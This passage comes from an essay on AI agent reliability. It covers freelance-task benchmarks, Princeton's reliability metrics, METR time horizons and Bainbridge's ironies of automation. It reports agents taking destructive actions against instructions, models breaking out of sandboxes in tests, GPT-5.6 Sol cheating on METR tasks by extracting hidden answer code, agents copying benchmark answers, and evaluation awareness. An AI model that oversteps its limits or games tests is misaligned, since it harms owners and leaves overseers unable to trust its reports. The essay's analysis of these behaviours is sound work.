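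MCAS also acted against the wishes of the people in charge, but it could only move the tail. An agent with a browser and a payment card, or with access to a company's servers, can do harm in more ways than its owner can list.

Employees sometimes exceed their authority too. A buyer might order stock without approval, or a technician might clean up a server that somebody was using. Companies reduce the damage with spending limits, restricted keys and second signatures, which also work for agents. But companies also rely on employees' fear of losing their jobs and their sense that some actions are serious enough to check first. The egg and database cases suggest that companies should not count on an agent to recognize which actions those are.

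### An irregular boundary between success and failure

The tasks an agent can do reliably are harder to describe than the conditions in which an autopilot works reliably. Agents complete some projects that would take a professional days but fail at others that would take minutes.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of how these systems fail. The researchers collected 240 freelance projects, mostly from professionals who find work through the website Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, games, audio and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The researchers left out physical work and anything that required a team or conversations with the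 client.

An agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still be below professional standard. This is another example of the problem of incomplete contracts.

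The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement this high is easy to reach when almost every project fails, as happened in the first round. Two judges who each accepted one project in forty at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

The researchers sorted the agents' faults into four groups after reading the written reasons for about 400 judgements. A piece of work could have more than one fault.

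| Fault | Share of agents' work | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes between views |

These shares describe agents from 2025 and have probably changed since. Most of the failures given as examples are also easy to notice. A client who opens an empty file knows at once that something is wrong, unlike a landlord who reads a wrong answer about tenancy law.

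Scores have risen very quickly. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. In July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, by Fable 5 from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that newer model, 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives the same figures from the public ranking of 10 November 2026.

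Part of the rise comes from a better setup for the agents. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each draft, and the original agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety added this step because agents tend to overrate their own work.

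The best model still falls short on 58.7% of the projects, and the failures are hard to predict. In the July data, success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer. Agents still could not transcribe music or playtest a fast-moving game, although a skilled person can do both quickly. They could finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take people hours.

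Differences in training and tools probably explain much of this. Developers can train models on huge numbers of programs and test the results automatically, which should make models better at programming if Karpathy's argument about verification is right. Fewer recordings come with an accurate score. An agent also has to perceive what it is working on, so one that reads text well but follows moving images poorly will have trouble playing a game whose code it could easily write.

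People's skills are uneven too, but they cluster in ways that employers understand. A good architect may be bad at bookkeeping, but someone who can program a game can nearly always play it well enough to notice that it is broken. Employers rely on such connections when they judge an applicant by a few samples of work. With agents, a good result on one project is weaker evidence of how they will do on the next.

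AI abilities can all improve smoothly while remaining far apart. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found steady improvement across the whole range, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. This finding is mainly about how abilities change over time rather than how much they differ, and it covers only text. In November 2026 the management scholar Ethan Mollick still described Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI", an artificial general intelligence with uneven abilities (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

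A high score on the index would not mean that agents could replace freelancers altogether. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The index covers the less open-ended part of freelance work because its researchers required every brief to contain enough information to finish the job. Real clients change their minds and leave things out. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

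### Are these old specification errors?

Leveson and Turner blamed most computer-related accidents on flawed requirements, and a sceptic could extend their argument to every case above. Epic's developers asked for a model that matched hospital records when they needed one that gave early warnings. The bathroom brief specified a photorealistic picture, and the system produced one. On this view, machines have always carried out badly written instructions, and the remedy is to write better ones.

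Missing requirements do not seem to explain all of these errors. Supplying one might well have prevented the sepsis error, since developers could have removed antibiotic orders from the inputs and tested the model only on data from before treatment. But Lemkin had already told Replit's agent to change nothing, and the rule on rental assistance was in the city's law and on its website. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar problem with its model Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs that it represented these actions as transgressions while it carried them out, so adding another instruction seems unlikely to prevent them.

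The theory becomes too broad to be useful if the sceptic answers that the true specification is the training objective. On that view, the chatbot's model met its specification, because developers trained it to produce likely text and it did. Every mistake by a learned system then counts as a specification error, even when nobody knows how to write the correct specification. Boeing's engineers could rewrite the MCAS rule, but developers have no formula for "true statements about New York law" to substitute for the training objective.

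These failures often have an old cause, since people have always given incomplete instructions, but developers have to repair them in new ways. In a fixed machine, engineers can read the resulting procedure and correct it. In a learned system, training fills the gap with behaviour that nobody chose, and developers can only change it indirectly, by training again, or contain it with permissions and checks. The sceptic's account is worst at explaining the irregular boundary between what these systems can and can't do. A badly written requirement doesn't explain why an agent can write a game but can't playtest it.

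### What better models have changed

A different objection is that, even if all this is true, the errors are temporary. Models improve every few months, so a catalogue of failures from 2024 and 2025 may soon be only of historical interest. System cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, give this objection some support.

In at least one test, AI models have become much less likely to act beyond their instructions. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking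 behavior* (2026). The scenarios were built to tempt the models, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary use, but they do show a clear decline.

False statements have become less common too. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model hallucinated, or confidently stated falsehoods, much less than Sonnet 4.6. It reported the same improvement in sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

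Errors of judgement have been more persistent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November card, which still reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" and poor calibration about novelty, meaning that the model misjudges how new an idea is. These faults are harder to notice than an empty file or a wiped database. To prevent the cruder errors, developers have combined training with other safeguards. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra to respect security boundaries and also added automated checks that block harmful responses.

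Progress has not been steady. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models' own behaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Test results are also becoming harder to interpret. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked a suspicion of being tested to some choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little idea of how this suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

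Greater capability is no reason to expect learned shortcuts or badly chosen measures to disappear. If past records contain a clue that will be missing in practice, a more powerful learner will find it faster. A system with broad medical knowledge might recognise that an antibiotic order reveals the answer, but its developers would still have to know about the problem and reward the system for ignoring the order. Similarly, a more capable writer can produce more pages for the client who pays by the page, but the client gets a better report only if someone also finds a way to measure accuracy.

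## Measuring reliability apart from capability

Researchers can run each task several times to see whether an agent always fails at the same tasks or at different ones on each run. Two measures summarise the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass@5 is 99.97% but its pass^5 is only 33%. Another agent with the same overall success rate might always succeed on 80% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, in which case its pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 80%.

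### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy, by which they mean the share of tasks an agent completes. For their February 2026 preprint, they tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 18 months. The final version, for the machine learning conference ICML, covers 15 models over 24 months.

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds, change bookings and cancel flights for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

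Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also tested the agents with five rewordings of each instruction, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with altered data formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model then checked the record of the run for errors and broken rules.

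From these runs the team computed twelve metrics, grouped under the four parts of reliability.

| Part | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
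| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered formats and tool names, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
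| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the breaches are when they occur |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The researchers report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. For example, one agent on Princeton's public results website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, broke a rule on 6% of its tasks. The average severity of these breaches was 0.53, where 1 is the worst. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 0.03, and subtracting that from 1 gives a safety score of 0.97, which looks excellent even if a few of the breaches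 were serious.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. It adds recoverability and governability as qualities for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

### Small gains in reliability

Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while the open web gives an agent more ways to go wrong. If so, reliability is harder to achieve on more open-ended tasks. But two benchmarks are weak evidence for this, since they also differ in difficulty and other ways.

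Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats. They were more sensitive to wording, especially on GAIA, where a rephrased question could start an agent on a different web search and any misunderstanding could grow in later steps. A machine that accepts only a few inputs in a set form doesn't have this weakness.

Calibration improved clearly, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't use those reports to tell which results to check. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which completed 80% of its tasks, had a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Someone who reviewed only its low-confidence work would catch only slightly more errors than someone who picked tasks at random.

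Recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach, and severe breaches became rare but did not disappear. Rabanser and colleagues think tests like theirs could have exposed the weaknesses behind the Replit and Operator failures before release. However, they inferred this after the failures and did not test those products.

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed 15 agents. The newest used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

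The overall gains in reliability look smaller on some scales than on others. The least reliable agent on the tracker completed 16.7% of its tasks and had a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable completed 74.6% and scored 0.87. The most reliable agent's accuracy was therefore more than four times as high, but its reliability was only about a quarter higher. Reliability still lags, but by much less, when the comparison is based on how far each agent fell short of a perfect score. The most reliable agent's share of failed tasks was 70% lower, and the gap between its reliability score and a perfect 1 was 58% lower.

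In *New Paper*, an essay about the February results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons they might be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Reliability could also be improving quickly in absolute terms, even if accuracy is improving faster, and a straight line through their data would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect that pace to continue, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

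They also consider whether very high accuracy would make reliability unimportant, since an agent that never fails is automatically consistent. They estimate, by judgement rather than calculation, that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for this. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

On GAIA, some agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and many went straight to a website that had a copy of them. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version.

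### A flaw in the consistency score

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency did not measure what the researchers intended. They wanted to compare the variance in an agent's results on a task with the largest variance possible at that success rate. If p is the share of runs that succeeded, that maximum is p(1 − p). The formula divided the observed variance by this maximum and subtracted the ratio from one.

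This comparison gives no information when results are pass/fail. Any five runs with three successes have the same variance, p(1 − p), so the ratio would be 1 for every task with mixed results. The researchers had also used the sample variance, which estimates the variance of a larger population and is larger by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 and the score was −0.25, which their program replaced with zero.

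The preprint's score was the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded or all five failed, so a task with four successes got the same zero as a task with two. The outcome consistency of 30% to 75% that the researchers reported in February is this share.

This share is useful to know, but it depends on accuracy. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would get five matching results on 59% of tasks, compared with only 6% for an agent with a 50% chance. The share also depends on the number of runs. With ten runs instead of five, the 59% would fall to 35%.

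After four readers pointed out the mistake, the researchers changed the formula to (2p − 1)². It gives 1 when all the runs agree, 0.36 for four successes in five, 0.04 for three in five, and 0 for an even split. The change is equivalent to dividing the variance by 0.25, the largest variance a pass/fail task can have, rather than by a figure that changes with p. Removing only the factor of K/(K − 1) would still have left every mixed task with a score of zero.

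The new formula distinguishes between mixed tasks, but it still depends on accuracy. Averaged over all tasks, the score equals (2a − 1)² + 4V, where a is the agent's overall accuracy and V is the variance of its success rates from task to task. V can't be negative, so an agent with 90% accuracy scores at least 0.64, however erratic it is. The minimum falls to zero at 50% accuracy and rises again below that, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. On the tracker, the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while the lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy.

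The ICML version still describes the metrics as independent of accuracy, and an appendix keeps the older claim that outcome consistency isolates random variation from capability. The outcome consistency score can distinguish between agents of equal accuracy. At 60% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. But it is a poor measure of trends over time, because the formula itself could make progress look flat. If successive models went from 20% to 80% accuracy, the minimum score would fall from 0.36 to zero and then return to 0.36.

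The finding of small gains does not depend on this metric, which makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Another component, the Brier score, errs in the opposite direction. It is calculated here as one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so an agent that gives every task the same well-calibrated confidence scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore come from accuracy alone.

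### How errors compound

A small failure rate matters more when a job has many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and every step is essential, it completes a 20-step job 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step job only 37% of the time. To complete the 20-step job 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

These figures assume that any mistake ruins the job. If the agent notices and repairs half its mistakes, the failure rate per step falls to 0.5% and it completes the 20-step job 90% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes the job 98% of the time. Whether the agent can repair a mistake depends on what kind it is. An agent can usually fix a program that crashes with an error message, but it may never notice that it misread a number in the first step.

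### Ord's half-life model

To compare tasks of different lengths, researchers use the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Length means the time a skilled person needs, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes. METR, a research nonprofit, fits a curve to an agent's results on tasks of many lengths, then uses it to estimate the lengths at which the agent would succeed 50% and 80% of the time. The tasks range from small jobs on a computer to machine learning research, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

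In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's data, in which an agent has a constant hazard rate. This means it has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Reliability engineers make the same assumption about machines on the level stretch of the bathtub curve. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

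If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). The 80% horizon is therefore ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) times T, or about 0.32T, and the 99% horizon is about T/70. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours could do tasks of 97 minutes at 80% reliability and a little over four minutes at 99%.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to his model's prediction given the noise in the data. Ord's model fitted Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. Ord's model predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

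METR has since remeasured Opus 4.5 on a larger set of tasks. The table uses values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column gives the 80% horizon that a constant hazard rate would imply.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon implied by Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 | 1.6 hours |
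| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 | 5.6 hours |

All six ratios are well below 0.32, which suggests that the assumption of a constant rate is wrong. They are not six independent results, because the models were tested on the same tasks, and no single ratio is conclusive. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 80% horizon runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the 95 minutes that Ord's model implies.

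Ord now thinks that an AI agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool in reliability engineering. The distribution has a second parameter, k, which determines how the failure rate changes over time. A k of 1 means a constant rate, a higher k means a rising rate, as in worn machinery, and a lower k means a falling one. Every AI model in the analysis had a k below 1, and most were around 0.6. With that value, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is close to most of the ratios in the table.

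The failure rate can fall as a task goes on even if agents don't become more careful. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and agents fail at many of those early on, so the tasks they are still working on after hours are mostly ones that suit them. This probably explains part of the pattern, because agents' abilities are so uneven.

People had a k of about 0.37. They would succeed more often than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks, and less often on very short ones. Ord had suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also noted that combining people of different skill levels in one curve could produce a similar shape.

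The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a k of 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds, while a constant failure rate gives four minutes. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. METR's measurements can't yet show how long a task can be if an agent is to complete it 99% of the time.

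### Progress in time horizons, and cheating

METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, doubling roughly every 129 days on its current estimate. Because the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about nine to fourteen months after they reach 50%. This does not contradict the Princeton results, because the 80% horizon is still based on a success rate and could rise without an agent getting any better at recognising its own mistakes.

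According to Metavert, METR has published no time horizon for the newest agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. That leaves few tasks for testing stronger agents.

Cheating has made the results harder to interpret. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes exploited the test instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted such attempts as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

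METR also tried discarding the attempts. R&D World reported that this removed the data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

None of these rules cleanly measures capability. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underrates an agent that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success overrates one that cheated because it was stuck. It is clearer that cheating should count as a failure of reliability, since a client who asked for working software has not received it.

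Sol was an extreme case, but the longest horizons are probably somewhat inflated for other models too. METR reviewed runs that its scoring had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

### Systematic or erratic errors

An agent that fails on a long task might make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which is more common by splitting a model's error into bias, which stays the same across repeated attempts, and variance, which changes. The share of the error that comes from variance, which they call "error-incoherence", is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

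The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally sampled at least 30 answers to each question or task. In every setting, the models' errors became more erratic as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty could have caused this. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were noticeably more erratic. Length therefore seems to matter apart from difficulty, although a model that has made a mistake may also take longer because of it.

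Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Part of the trend on hard questions may follow from how incoherence is defined. Suppose a programming task has a single pass/fail test and a model passes it with probability p. The squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p, so the error-incoherence (variance divided by total error) is p. A weak model that never passes has an incoherence of 0, and a stronger one that passes 30% of the time has an incoherence of 0.3. The researchers used a different error formula for the questions they gave Qwen3, but a model that starts to get some of those right will also become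 less consistent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour, and are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This conclusion extrapolates a long way from tests of 2025 models on tasks with known answers. Sol's cheating also shows that a strong model can go wrong in a recognisable direction. The researchers think their results make it more important to study how training rewards the wrong behaviour.

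The distinction matters for making an agent more reliable, because repetition reduces only erratic errors. If an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three runs is right about 90% of the time. If all three runs make the same mistake, voting doesn't help, just as a second shutdown channel doesn't help when it runs the same faulty program as the first. Voting also works only before an irreversible action, since three runs can each propose a refund but only one should send it.

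## Finding errors before they do harm

Running an agent several times and taking a vote can remove some errors, but most organisations rely on a person to check the work before anyone acts on it. Checking whether a machined part is correct takes very little time and money, while checking the result of an open-ended task can take nearly as much as doing the task.

### Gauges and judgement

A factory can check the diameter of a steel pin with a plate that has two holes, one at the largest allowed size and one at the smallest. A good pin goes through the larger hole but not the smaller one. The test takes seconds, and the inspector doesn't need to know how to run a lathe, because engineers have already decided what counts as correct. Because a cutting tool wears gradually, each pin is much like the one before it, and measuring every fiftieth pin is often enough to show that the machine is drifting.

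Parts of a legal brief are almost as easy to check. A senior lawyer can confirm in minutes that the cited cases exist. Finding out whether the brief omits the client's best argument is much harder, because the lawyer has to know the law well enough to think of the argument and may have to repeat much of the research. Checking a sample is also less useful, because agents' abilities are so uneven that twenty good briefs on contract law are weak evidence that the next one, on tax, will be good.

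*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction in scientific reviewing. People can quickly confirm that a reference is invented or the formatting is wrong, but they cannot quickly validate an output that depends on expert judgement.

Experts often disagree about such judgements. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics checked 40 data analyses by AI agents for major errors, with three reviewers per analysis. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is too inconsistent for a factory to accept from a gauge.

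Reviewers also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials of ordinary peer review in which reviewers checked papers containing known major errors. In one trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Relying on people to check automated systems caused trouble in factories and power stations long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. In her account, the designer thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to remove them, but the designer's own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in running the plant. The designer also leaves the operator with whatever tasks proved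 too difficult to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.

Operators mostly watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, which requires manual skill that fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of watching, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Operators are also likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal.

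Knowledge fades in the same way. People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

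Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes decisions better than a person can, then asks a person to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company automated the process because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking the computer.

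Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Machines should fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training should also cover general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

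### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes what happened in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. When the readings disagreed, the autopilot switched off and left two surprised copilots in control while the captain was resting. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the aircraft was outside the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. It stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds,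 but neither copilot mentioned it, and the crew never attempted the manoeuvre that could have saved the aircraft.

The handover had several of the features that worried Bainbridge. It came suddenly, in unusual conditions, to people who had not been flying by hand. Neither copilot had received in-flight, high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

BEA also found faults in the cockpit's design. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle as invalid and silenced the stall warning, although the aircraft was still stalled.

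According to the BEA, the safety model assumed that a crew could always control the aircraft at first and then quickly diagnose the problem. On Flight 447, the crew failed to control the flight path, which also made it impossible for them to understand the situation. Boeing's analysis of MCAS relied on a similar assumption about how pilots would react.

### Which ironies apply to text and code

Someone who reviews a contract or a piece of code usually has more time than a pilot. They can look things up, ask a colleague or come back tomorrow. Quick reactions matter only when an agent is acting on a live system, such as a customer database. But a reviewer can still lose concentration, lack practice or lack knowledge that the machine can draw on.

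People can also trust the machine too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

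*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and the error rate was high, so the figures don't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in hospitals.

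The bias gets worse when checking takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. Reviewers are therefore most likely to give in to the bias when they check open-ended work.

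People who supervise agents miss errors as well. In a small user study for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants worked with an agent that operated a computer for them. Some checked its work thoroughly, while others barely looked at it. Together, the person and agent got one of nine attempts wrong on the first task, five of ten on the second and ten of twelve on the third, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

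Bainbridge's advice to make a computer's decisions easy to follow helps with some of these errors. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared an ordinary chat record with a diagram of the agent's steps. People who saw the diagram remembered more of the steps, and the diagram helped most clearly when the mistake was visible in them. It was less useful when an agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location, because a diagram can show that the agent checked the location without showing that the answer was wrong.

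Professionals don't always copy a machine's output. The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that physicians' notes were statistically indistinguishable whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. This suggests that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text, though the result would be the same if they had ignored it.

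Ignoring the machine can be a mistake too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. On these cases, the physicians with access to the model would have done better by overruling it less. Supervising the model was therefore close to Bainbridge's impossible task, although real patients don't come with neatly written case descriptions.

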